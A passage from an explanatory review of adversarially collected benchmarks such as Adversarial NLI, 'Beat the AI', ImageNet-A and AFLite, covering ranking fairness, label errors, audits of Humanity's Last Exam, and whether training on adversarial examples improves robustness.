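The probabilities that models assign to the correct label support the same conclusion. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) ran the original adversaries on the development sets and sorted the examples into six overlapping categories, mostly by the reasoning they require. The BERT adversary gave the correct label an average probability of 10% to 13% in round 1, depending on the category, compared with 25% to 33% in round 2 and 29% to 34% in round 3. BERT therefore did worst on the round in which it was the adversary. If difficulty alone decided the scores, it should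 have done worst on the later rounds, where writers had to beat stronger models.

The RoBERTa models from rounds 2 and 3 also tended to give the same answers, with a correlation of 0.70 between their predictions. Some of that agreement may come from their largely overlapping training data.

"Beat the AI" allows a cleaner comparison, because all three kinds of model can learn from SQuAD alone. The table gives exact match on the test questions, averaged over ten runs for every model except the original adversaries. The last column is the human score, based on one randomly chosen person per question.

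| Questions written against | Original adversary | Adversary retrained | Other two models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0 | 11.6 | BERT 46.4, RoBERTa 48.9 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 0.0 | 18.9 | BiDAF 8.6, RoBERTa 31.3 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 | 16.1 | BiDAF 8.3, BERT 17.3 | 58.7 |

RoBERTa scores slightly higher than BERT on the questions written against BiDAF, where neither model was in the loop, but BERT scores slightly higher on the questions written against RoBERTa. When Bartolo and colleagues trained both models on SQuAD and all three new datasets, BERT kept its small lead on the questions written against RoBERTa, 43.0% to 41.6%, and RoBERTa led on those written against BERT, 55.1% to 52.1%. They suggest that each class of model may have its own weaknesses. BERT's leads on RoBERTa's questions are only a little larger than the variation between runs, so they are modest evidence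 for this explanation.

BiDAF is different because, when retrained, it does better on the questions written against it than on those written against the other two models. It scores low mainly because it is a weak model, regardless of which model the questions were written against.

None of the three models comes within 40 points of the human score on the questions collected with RoBERTa in the loop. Selection against one run, or even one model family, cannot account for most of that gap, so the models had difficulties in common.

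### Errors that most models of the time share

The image classification test set ImageNet-A shows how far such common difficulties can extend. To build it for *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) chose 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photos, and downloaded new pictures for them from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They left the pictures unaltered and applied adversarial filtering, keeping only those that ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, got wrong.

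The researchers filtered the photos with two ResNet-50 models, which classified ten crops of each photo. They deleted a photo if either model got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then kept at most 15 photos for each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, and picked clear, valid photos by hand. For the dragonfly class, the basic filter reduced 81,413 downloads to 8,925, which were then cut to a shortlist of 1,452 and finally to 80. The whole dataset has 7,500 photos.

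A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, scored 2.17%, much lower than the retrained models in "Beat the AI". The strictness of the filter helps explain the difference. If an item survives only when several independent runs all fail on it, few items missed by chance remain, and most of the rest are errors shared by models similar to the adversary. In the example with 1,000 items, requiring two failures lowers the twin's expected score from 17% to 10%, and requiring five lowers it to 1.5%. Ten crops of one photo are not independent runs, but using them also removes photos that a model got wrong by a narrow margin. The floor is also lower because guessing among 200 classes scores only 0.5%.

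Other models made many of the same errors as ResNet-50. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2%, and the larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. A ResNet-50 first trained on a collection with about 21,000 classes scored 11.4%. DeiT-base, a vision Transformer that does not use the convolutions ResNets rely on, had the best score in these experiments, 28.2%. For comparison, a close relative of ResNet-50 scored 89.2% on ordinary ImageNet photos of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the photos fooled every model they tried, but the scores also show that the photos fooled some models far less often than others.

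The pattern becomes clearer with more models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots the accuracy of 204 models on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos. The plot bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, about 76% on ImageNet, and the paper calls this bend a knee. Models below that point are close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above it, every extra percentage point on ImageNet brings an improvement of at least 8% on ImageNet-A.

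The flat part of the plot is evidence that ImageNet-A reflects more than ResNet-50's quirks. Weaker models had no part in the filtering, yet they failed on nearly all of the photos. If their mistakes had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, they would have got many of the photos right.

ImageNet-A's filter pushed scores to their minimum at exactly ResNet-50's level of ability, but scores climbed quickly for models slightly better than ResNet-50. This steep rise is evidence against the idea that the photos are hard for any model. Taori and colleagues contrast it with results on new test sets that nobody filtered against a model, where scores drop less at first but better models close the gap slowly. They infer that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder test in the long run.

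*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering language datasets with stronger adversaries lowered the scores of all the fine-tuned models it compared. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did little better than chance on Adversarial NLI, as Williams and colleagues note, even though it had 175 billion parameters and had never been in the loop.

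Such shared failures can still be short-lived. Taori and colleagues note that BERT scored 86% on SWAG two months after the test came out, while earlier models had stayed below 60%. They take this as further evidence that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the kind of model that existed when the tests were made.

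## Do these test sets rank other models fairly?

A benchmark whose percentages are hard to interpret can still be useful if better models score higher than worse ones. Adversarially collected test sets do not always meet this condition, and Adversarial NLI's results include a clear exception. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same data, SNLI and MultiNLI, and tested both models on ordinary pairs and all three adversarial rounds.

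| Test data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as the training data | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| Round 1, written against BERT | 0.0 | 47.6 |
| Round 2, written against RoBERTa | 28.9 | 25.4 |
| Round 3, written against RoBERTa | 28.8 | 22.1 |
| All three rounds together | 19.8 | 31.1 |

RoBERTa does better than BERT on ordinary data but worse on rounds 2 and 3. The writers never tried to fool this particular RoBERTa model, but it probably scores lower than BERT because it resembles the ones they did try to fool.

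The reversal in round 3 is too large to be due to which pairs happened to be in the test set. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the 6.7-point gap is nearly four times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The 3.5-point gap in round 2 is less than twice its standard error, so it would be weak evidence alone. Both models score below chance, so BERT's lead means only that these pairs mislead it less often.

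The combined score restores the expected order, but only because it includes round 1, where BERT was guaranteed to score zero. Without that round, BERT would lead by about 29% to 24%. The combined ranking therefore depends on how many examples the benchmark includes from each round.

Training on the adversarial data removes most of BERT's advantage. When BERT and RoBERTa were both trained on all the available data, RoBERTa led by less than one point on each of rounds 2 and 3. XLNet, another pretrained model from 2019, beat both on those rounds, although RoBERTa did better on MultiNLI and round 1. Nie and colleagues conclude that the three models have different weaknesses, possibly because they were pretrained on different text. Kiela and colleagues write that results on Adversarial NLI do not differ dramatically across models. That is reasonable for these three models when trained on all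 the data, since they score within five points of each other on rounds 2 and 3, but it overlooks the change in ranking between RoBERTa and XLNet.

Three rounds with two kinds of adversary are too few to tell how common such reversals are. Collecting more would mean paying writers to attack one model after another. Adversarial filtering is much cheaper because researchers can reuse the same pool of examples with each new adversary.

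### How AFLite filters a dataset

The usual tool for this is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to build a test of common sense. Each question is a sentence with a blank and two possible answers. In one question, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, and a model has to work out who had less time to get ready for school.

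Crowd workers had written 53,000 valid questions, and the researchers wanted to remove those that a simple statistical pattern gives away. They proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, and leave those out of the final dataset.
2. Use this model to convert each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings do not change after this step.
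3. Choose 10,000 questions at random, and train a linear classifier to predict the answer from the embedding. Such a classifier can only add up the numbers with different weights, so it is much simpler than RoBERTa. Let it answer all the questions it has not learned from.
4. Do this 64 times, with a new random choice each time.
5. Give each question a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
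6. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
7. Go back to step 3 with the remaining questions. Stop when a pass removes fewer than 500, or when no more than 10,000 are left.

This left 12,282 questions. One question that AFLite removed said a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because it found one of the two "exciting", and asked which. A model can answer this by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey liked. A filter that looks for single words that favour one answer would miss this pattern, because "exciting" does not favour either answer in general.

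In Adversarial NLI, a pair's inclusion in the test set could depend on one answer from one model. AFLite averages over dozens of classifiers, so chance has less effect. But those classifiers all use embeddings from the same fine-tuned model. If that model represents some kind of sentence badly, the classifiers will tend to fail on such sentences, and the filter will keep them.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) describe AFLite as a practical approximation to an infeasible search through every large enough subset of a dataset for the one where classifiers do worst. They filtered SNLI with ESIM (an NLI model older than BERT), BERT and RoBERTa, in order of increasing strength. They then trained new models on each filtered dataset and measured their accuracy on its development set.

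| | Unfiltered | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (improved version) | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The three models keep the same order in every column, and RoBERTa stays ahead even on the data filtered with its own embeddings. Similarly, when Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet with the image classifier EfficientNet-B7, that classifier remained the best of eight models and lost the fewest points.

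These results count against the idea that filtering always changes the ranking, but the choice of adversary did affect the size of the gaps. RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the unfiltered data, 9.6 after filtering with BERT and 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa. People moved from 4.5 points behind RoBERTa to 15 points ahead of it. Le Bras and colleagues read the models' large losses as a sign that the original scores had exaggerated their ability. But the filter targeted a model, not people, so selection alone would also have moved people up the ranking.

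The SNLI experiment was an easy test of ranking because the three models come from different generations and differ clearly in ability. The models were also trained on filtered data, so their scores reflect changes in both training and testing.

### Eighteen models take turns as the adversary

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They compared 18 pretrained language models, many of them close in ability, and used each one in turn as the adversary. The weakest, a miniature BERT, scored 60.2% on MultiNLI, and the strongest, a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, scored 90.8%.

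The researchers filtered only the evaluation data and trained the models under evaluation on the full training set. In their version of AFLite, they trained linear classifiers on training examples and then also ran them on the evaluation examples. They removed every evaluation example with a predictability score of at least 0.75, with no limit per pass, and in most cases the first pass removed more than half of them. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

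They did this for four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. The questions in Cosmos QA are about personal stories, and those in SocialIQA are about social situations.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest DeBERTa model filtered it. Scores fell less on the two common-sense tests, where most models stayed far above chance.

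Filtering with the stronger adversaries also greatly distorted the ranking of the models on MultiNLI and SNLI. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, models that had done well on the unfiltered data still tended to rank high, but their exact order depended on the adversary.

Phang and colleagues also checked how a model's ranking changed when they tested it on a set filtered with its own pretrained base. No model rose, and nearly all fell, typically by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

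A few of the weakest models, including the smaller BERT, did slightly better when the adversary was strong than when it was weak. One explanation is that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak adversary fails on examples that contradict those shortcuts, so the filter keeps them, and other weak models then fail on them too. A strong adversary gets many of these examples right, so the filter removes them. If so, a test set built with a weak adversary would be biased against weak models in general, and leaving the adversary out of the ranking would not remove that bias.

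### Unfair tests or noisy ones?

Phang and colleagues themselves offer another possible explanation for the scrambled rankings. A strong filter leaves mostly examples that are very hard for all the models. If the models are close to guessing, their scores bunch together and small chance differences determine their order.

On MultiNLI, the strongest filters narrowed the spread of scores to about 10 points, with all 18 models between 35% and 45%. Models next to each other in the ranking were therefore less than 0.6 points apart on average, which would be about six pairs in a filtered set of 1,000.

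The unfiltered scores also suggest that noise affects the rankings. On MultiNLI, the top seven models were within 1.7 points of each other before filtering, so small changes in score could reorder them. On Cosmos QA, the same seven were spread over 13 points, and their ranking changed less after filtering.

But noise cannot easily explain why models did worse on tests filtered by their own base model. Random changes would move a model in the middle of the table up about as often as down, yet no model moved up. Some of the fall is unavoidable for models near the top, which have more room to move down than up, so the lack of any rise further down the table is better evidence of a real bias.

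A larger test set would reduce the noise but not the bias, since comparing models on more examples that the same adversary found hard would be just as unfair.

There is less evidence from tests that people wrote. Phang and colleagues trained their 18 models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on the development sets of Adversarial NLI. On round 1, about half of the models scored at chance, and the stronger ones scored clearly above it. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the type of model that writers had attacked in those rounds, scored well below chance. On the "Beat the AI" questions, stronger models generally did better, and the models used as adversaries showed signs of a particular disadvantage.

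These results are consistent with the filtering experiments, but only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had served as adversaries for human writers. Neither was among the strongest models in the study, and the strongest models had caused the greatest distortion when used as filters. Phang and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about human-written tests. A 2022 version of the study added a third method, using a program called TextFooler to alter existing examples, and again found that rankings could be unstable.

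### Bowman's case against adversarial benchmarks

Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI and co-authored the filtering study, has made the most sweeping criticism. In his talk at the 2022 workshop, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he argues that such tests cannot measure either the relative or the absolute performance of models.

His argument about relative performance starts from what he calls ranking artifacts, predictable patterns in a ranking that do not come from the models' ability. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, explain how they arise. A new model can beat the adversary by making fewer errors or by making different ones. If a test consists of the examples that the adversary got wrong, a model's score depends only on how many of those errors it shares:

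score = 1 − (examples that both get wrong) / (examples that the adversary gets wrong)

This formula omits errors that only the new model makes, because the test lacks the examples that would reveal them. Suppose researchers filter a pool of 1,000 examples with an adversary that gets 100 of them wrong, and then compare an improved version of the adversary with an unrelated new model.

| | Errors in the pool | Errors shared with the adversary | Accuracy on the pool | Score on the filtered test |
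|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| Improved version | 80 | 70 | 92% | 30% |
| Unrelated model | 120 | 40 | 88% | 60% |

The unrelated model scores lowest of the three on the pool, but it scores highest on the filtered test by a wide margin because the filter removed 80 of the 120 examples that the model got wrong. BERT's lead over RoBERTa on round 3 probably has a similar cause.

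Bowman and Dahl worry that ranking models on adversarially collected test sets would reward researchers for building models that are "different without being better". A researcher could do this deliberately, for instance by pretraining a new model only on text that the adversary (the model used to select the test examples) had never seen, so that the two would be less likely to make the same mistakes. They also point out that filtering can remove whole skills from a test. If the adversary handles negation well, few examples with negation will remain, and a new model that handles it badly will lose few points.

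Bowman (2021) makes the argument about absolute performance in more detail in an earlier paper, *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. Any model scores zero on a test made of its own errors, and models similar enough to it will also do badly, whatever their ability.

Even a careful and well-qualified reader sometimes disagrees with the majority about what a sentence implies. Someone could use the same method to collect these examples into a test on which that reader scores 0%. Bowman argues that the method's absolute scores are therefore meaningless as measures of ability.

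He also sampled papers that cite Adversarial NLI and found several that use its results to make general claims about language models without mentioning how the examples were chosen. One cites the results as evidence that language models ignore negation.

The thought experiment about people is convincing, but it doesn't fully support Bowman's conclusion. The reader's score of zero wouldn't show how well people in general would do, and a second careful reader could demonstrate this by taking the same test. Most other people would do well because the correct labels are the majority's. "Beat the AI" ran the same kind of check on models by retraining its adversaries.

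However, such checks do not solve the problem for a new model. To interpret its score, researchers need to know how closely its errors resemble the adversary's, which the score alone does not show. AFLite avoids the guaranteed zero because its classifiers are weaker than the models being evaluated. Bowman replies that it can still distort absolute scores by any amount, for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested.

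### How well do the replies hold up?

There is good evidence that adversarial examples are hard for more than one model. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with ESIM, RoBERTa lost 13.7 points, even though it is a far stronger model than ESIM. Nie and colleagues likewise argued that their writers had found weaknesses of a whole class of models. But a fair ranking also requires the added difficulty to affect all the models about equally, and on round 1 of Adversarial NLI it plainly did not.

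Stronger models still tended to do better on Cosmos QA, SocialIQA, the "Beat the AI" questions and all three filtered versions of SNLI. Bowman's claim that such tests cannot measure relative performance is therefore too strong if it means that their rankings contain no information. If neither of two models resembles the adversary, a large gap between them probably reflects a real difference in ability. A gap of a few points is much harder to interpret, and models on leaderboards are often only that far apart.

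Kiela and colleagues answer a different version of the criticism. They intended Dynabench to keep changing rather than become a permanent benchmark, and they recommend testing on all rounds as well as on good fixed test sets, perhaps with less weight on older rounds. They compare this to the regular WMT contests in machine translation, where nobody expects a score from 2014 to be comparable with one from 2016.

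The comparison with WMT addresses the complaint that scores change from year to year, but not the complaint that comparing models on the same year's test is unfair when some of them resemble the adversary. Combining rounds helps only if the adversaries were varied enough for their biases to cancel out. In Adversarial NLI, two of the three rounds targeted RoBERTa.

Kiela and colleagues propose reducing this unfairness by putting many different architectures in the loop, each trained with several random seeds. If every model in a comparison had the same role in collecting the data, all would be at a similar disadvantage and their ranking would be fairer. A model from outside the group could still benefit from making different errors. Kiela and colleagues concede that they cannot account for future models. They hope a varied group of good models will be a reasonable substitute, but say they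 cannot guarantee it.

Researchers can at least check for this kind of bias by comparing models inside and outside the group. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese language models, could be biased in the opposite direction. It kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) had refused to answer. Refusing was the safe response, so these families might have had an unfair advantage. The researchers compared 15 models from the five families with three from outside, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, on 2,345 questions. Two of the five families stood out with higher scores, and the paper notes that both are known for strong safety training. That explanation is plausible, but with only three outside models, the comparison cannot separate better training from favourable selection.

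The two sides come closest to agreeing on live comparisons, where people attack each model separately and researchers compare how often they succeed. Nie and colleagues already use error rates in this way. Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems, and in his talk Bowman accepts adversarial collection for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. Every model then faces examples written against it rather than a test built from another model's mistakes. The writers' success rates in "Beat the AI" were a small example. But a model released a year later would need its own attackers, with similar skill and the same rules, and avoiding this is a large part of why researchers use fixed test sets.

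## How much of the difficulty comes from wrong or disputed labels?

The calculations so far assume that the answer key is right. A benchmark marks a model's answer wrong whenever it differs from the key, even when the answer is right and the key is wrong. A dataset made up only of a model's apparent failures therefore includes errors in the key as well as the model's own. Key errors make up a larger share of those failures when the model is more accurate.

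### The arithmetic of label errors

Suppose that 2% of the labels in a pool of 1,000 examples are wrong, and that a model finds the truly correct answer 95% of the time. On the 980 correctly labelled examples, it makes 49 real errors. On the 20 mislabelled ones, it is right 19 times, and each of those right answers counts as a failure. (The one example where both the model and the key are wrong hardly matters.) So 19 of the 68 apparent failures, or 28%, are label errors. If e is the share of wrong labels and a is the model's true accuracy, then:

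share of label errors among apparent failures = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

| Model's true accuracy | Real errors | Right answers marked wrong | Share of label errors | Share after verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 147 | 17 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 49 | 19 | 28% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 19.8 | 67% | 5.5% |

The number of right answers marked wrong barely changes from row to row. Their share grows because the real errors disappear.

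The formula assumes that the model's errors are independent of label errors. If a confusing sentence misleads both the annotator and the model, the model will often give the same wrong answer as the annotator, and the example will not count as a failure. This would lower the share of failures that come from wrong labels. The share could be higher when people write examples for a bonus, because far more than 2% of their labels may be wrong.

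The last column applies the rule from Adversarial NLI, where an example passes if two verifiers agree with the writer's label, and a third breaks the tie if the first two disagree. If each verifier agrees with the writer with probability p, and there are only two possible labels, the example passes with probability p²(3 − 2p). If verifiers are right 90% of the time, 97.2% of correct labels pass, but only 2.8% of wrong ones. This works well as long as the verifiers make independent mistakes. If they misread a sentence in the same way as the writer, more wrong labels pass.

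The results from Adversarial NLI fit this pattern. Between rounds 1 and 2, the verified error rate fell by more than half, but apparent errors that the verifiers did not confirm fell only from 11.4% to 8.5% of all written pairs. Some of these unconfirmed pairs were probably ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

### Examples on which people disagree

A 2% error rate may be too low for SNLI and MultiNLI. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 pairs from the two datasets. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, and they blocked workers who did badly on easy test questions. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Even if every other label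 is right, the changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets.

One of the SNLI pairs has a wrong label and another has a disputed one. In the first, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original annotators chose entailment by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral, so the original label was a mistake. In the second, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The original annotators again chose entailment by three votes to two, but the new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral, so no single label is correct.

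Under the rule above, the label "entailment" would pass verification about 1% of the time for the headphones example and 50% of the time for the parachute example.

Models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most annotator agreement to about 50% on those with the least. A test set made up of a model's failures will therefore contain unusually many disputed examples.

When Phang and colleagues filtered SNLI and MultiNLI with 18 different adversaries, they found that the stronger the adversary, the less the original annotators had agreed on the examples that remained. Agreement was consistently high on the examples removed in the first pass, whichever model did the filtering. Combining several adversaries might make a test fairer to each of them, but it would not solve this problem, because filtering with any of them leaves a higher share of disputed examples. Phang and colleagues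 could not determine whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

The questions written for "Beat the AI" show a similar trend. As the adversary model improved, the share of questions that passed a check by other people fell by about 5 points. Human F1 on the test questions that passed also fell, from 78.5 for questions written against BiDAF to 76.9 for BERT and 73.7 for RoBERTa.

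Both declines are imprecise measures of bad labels. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that their check can discard valid questions, since three non-experts may all miss a hard answer. It can also accept doubtful ones, because only one of the three had to match the writer. Still, disputed answers can explain only a small part of the gap between models and people. Human F1 fell by less than 5 points, while the models trailed people by more than 40 points in exact match on the questions written against RoBERTa.

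### How the interface can tilt a close call

In his 2022 talk, Bowman warned that the usual interfaces make it easy to accidentally skew subjective judgements against the target model. Suppose the writer's target label for the parachute pair is entailment. If the model also predicts entailment, the writer has failed and tries something else, but if it predicts neutral, the writer has apparently fooled it, and the verifiers may well agree with the writer's label.

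When readers are evenly split over a pair's label, half would agree with the model, but the pair can enter the test set only if the model gave the answer that the test will count as wrong. The model therefore gets no credit for close calls on which it agreed with the writer. Writers may be more tempted to submit such pairs when they choose the label themselves, since they can pick whichever defensible answer the model did not give. Hiding the model's answer from the verifiers would keep it from influencing them, but an evenly split pair would still pass half the time.

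### An expert reads Adversarial NLI

Williams and colleagues made the most direct check of the labels in Adversarial NLI. An expert with a decade of experience in linguistics and NLI read all 3,200 development pairs and disagreed with the label on 3.3% of them in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3. About 3% of the pairs could reasonably have had more than one label.

The rate of disagreement fell slightly as the adversaries got stronger, although the arithmetic might suggest that it would rise. The difference is only a few pairs per round and could be chance. But pairs that the expert tagged as debatable, which often involve opinions, became three times as common between rounds 1 and 3. The paper suggests that the new kinds of text in round 3 may explain the increase.

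These wrong and ambiguous labels would lower a perfect reader's score by at most about 6 points. The RoBERTa model trained on all the available data scored 53.7% on the full test set, so most of its failures must have other causes. The true number of bad labels may be somewhat higher, because the expert was tagging the reasoning behind each given label, and knowing a label may make a reader more inclined to accept it.

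Some of the expert's judgements are debatable. The expert rejected the label "neutral" for a passage on how to limbo paired with the hypothesis "limbo is a type of dance", although the passage never calls limbo a dance. Other labels depend on when someone reads the question, such as whether a 2012 television film "is 7 years old this year". The label of the "Toolbox Murders" pair was correct in 2019 but is now wrong.

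### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Checking an answer key is much harder when few people can answer the questions. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, and its organisers accepted a question only if leading AI models failed it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the answers as unambiguous and easily verifiable in their paper on the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

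This selection could have greatly increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys. By their figures, about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted questions stumped the models. A question with a wrong key nearly always passes such a filter, because a model would have to make the same mistake to match the key. If 4% of the attempted questions had wrong keys, they would have made up about a fifth of those that passed, leaving expert reviewers to find them.

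Several audits indicate that many wrong or disputed labels got through. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, describes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse used one of its agents and outside experts to check 321 of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to check the answers fully.

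The organisers responded with a lower estimate. The September 2025 revision of their preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reports 18% expert disagreement on a health-focused set of questions, or 25% under a counting method closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much expert disagreement it takes to count an answer as wrong.

The physics questions have similar problems. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 questions that require several steps of reasoning. They found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible, and reported them to the organisers. The lead author is listed as a contributor to the exam, so the criticism does not come only from outsiders.

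The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. It approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores, so the nearly three quarters of questions that were revised or classed as uncertain did not all have wrong answers. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on text-only questions with a revised problem or answer, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full text-only set. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, these gains of 38 and 10 points imply that those questions made up about a quarter of the text-only set.

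The seven models with published results gained between 8 and 12 points on the full set and stayed in the same order, apart from two that had been tied. The faulty questions had lowered all seven scores but had little effect on the ranking. The corrections may favour the models slightly, because the human experts who made the final decisions saw answers and proposed repairs from leading models and may have accepted some plausible mistakes.

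One correction could be disputed. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. A question asked how often drafts are accepted if both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than always, because hardware calculations can differ by small amounts. The auditors changed it to always, which is right in theory, but the original answer describes what can happen on a real computer.

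### Scoring mislabelled, ambiguous and hard examples

If an example is mislabelled, its answer key should be corrected and every model rescored. If that is impossible, the example should be dropped, since a model can get it right only by repeating the mistake. Model failures are useful for finding such examples. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 evaluation of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and reports two wrong keys among 73 questions. But this procedure corrects only the mistakes that lower models' scores. It misses wrong keys that several models match, so auditors should also check a random sample of the questions that models get right.

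For an ambiguous example, the scorer can accept every defensible answer. One physics question that Yeadon and colleagues dropped, about metal fatigue, requires a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumes 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. Better wording could fix this question but not the parachute pair. Nie, Zhou and Bansal recommend comparing the model's probabilities with the distribution of people's answers instead.

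The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far a model's label probabilities are from the distribution of human labels. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. On the disputed SNLI pairs, the best model had a distance of 0.22, compared with 0.06 for a second group of 100 people and 0.38 for giving every label the same probability. On the MultiNLI pairs, no model did better than equal probabilities. The most accurate models were often not the closest to human opinion, so accuracy does not reveal this weakness. This scoring is expensive because it needs many human labels for each example.

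A hard example has a clear answer that people or models often miss, so ordinary accuracy is the right score. Disagreement alone does not prove that an example is ambiguous. One passage in Adversarial NLI describes an Indian politician whose brother was a novelist, and the hypothesis is that he had a brother who was "a novelist and a politician". One of the three verifiers chose entailment, but the passage does not mention whether the brother was also in politics, so neutral is clearly correct. Deleting every example without unanimous labels would remove this one, along with much of the difficulty the benchmark was meant to measure.

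## Does training on such data make models more robust, and do more rounds help?

Examples that make an unfair test can still be useful for training, as even Bowman accepts. Training on adversarial examples usually improves scores on other adversarial examples, but it has often made no difference or lowered scores on independently made tests. Hate speech detection may be an exception.

Adversarial NLI doesn't establish whether training on adversarially collected data makes models more robust. RoBERTa's score on the benchmark's test set rose sharply after training on all three rounds, but the test examples were collected the same way as the new training examples. The rise also doesn't show whether an equal number of ordinary examples would have helped as much.

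### A randomised comparison

Kaushik and colleagues made that comparison for question answering. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA (a pretrained model from 2020), or questions with no model to fool. In total, 741 people wrote questions. All three groups worked from the same pool of passages, the first 100 words of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and earned $0.75 for five questions. Writers trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay.

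The researchers then built training sets of equal size. For each passage where at least one of the five questions had fooled BERT, they counted the successes and drew that number of questions in three ways:

- the questions that fooled BERT
- a random choice from all five questions written against BERT, successful or not
- a random choice from the five questions written with no model

Each set had about 11,300 training questions. The researchers did the same for ELECTRA, with about 14,600 questions per set. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set.

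The table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on the three BERT-based sets. The first three tests are the development sets from "Beat the AI". The next four come from a collection of 12 datasets that other researchers had built from sources such as news, trivia and biomedical papers.

| Tested on | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions written against BERT | Trained on questions written with no model |
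|---|---|---|---|
| Written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Written against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Average of all 12 outside datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

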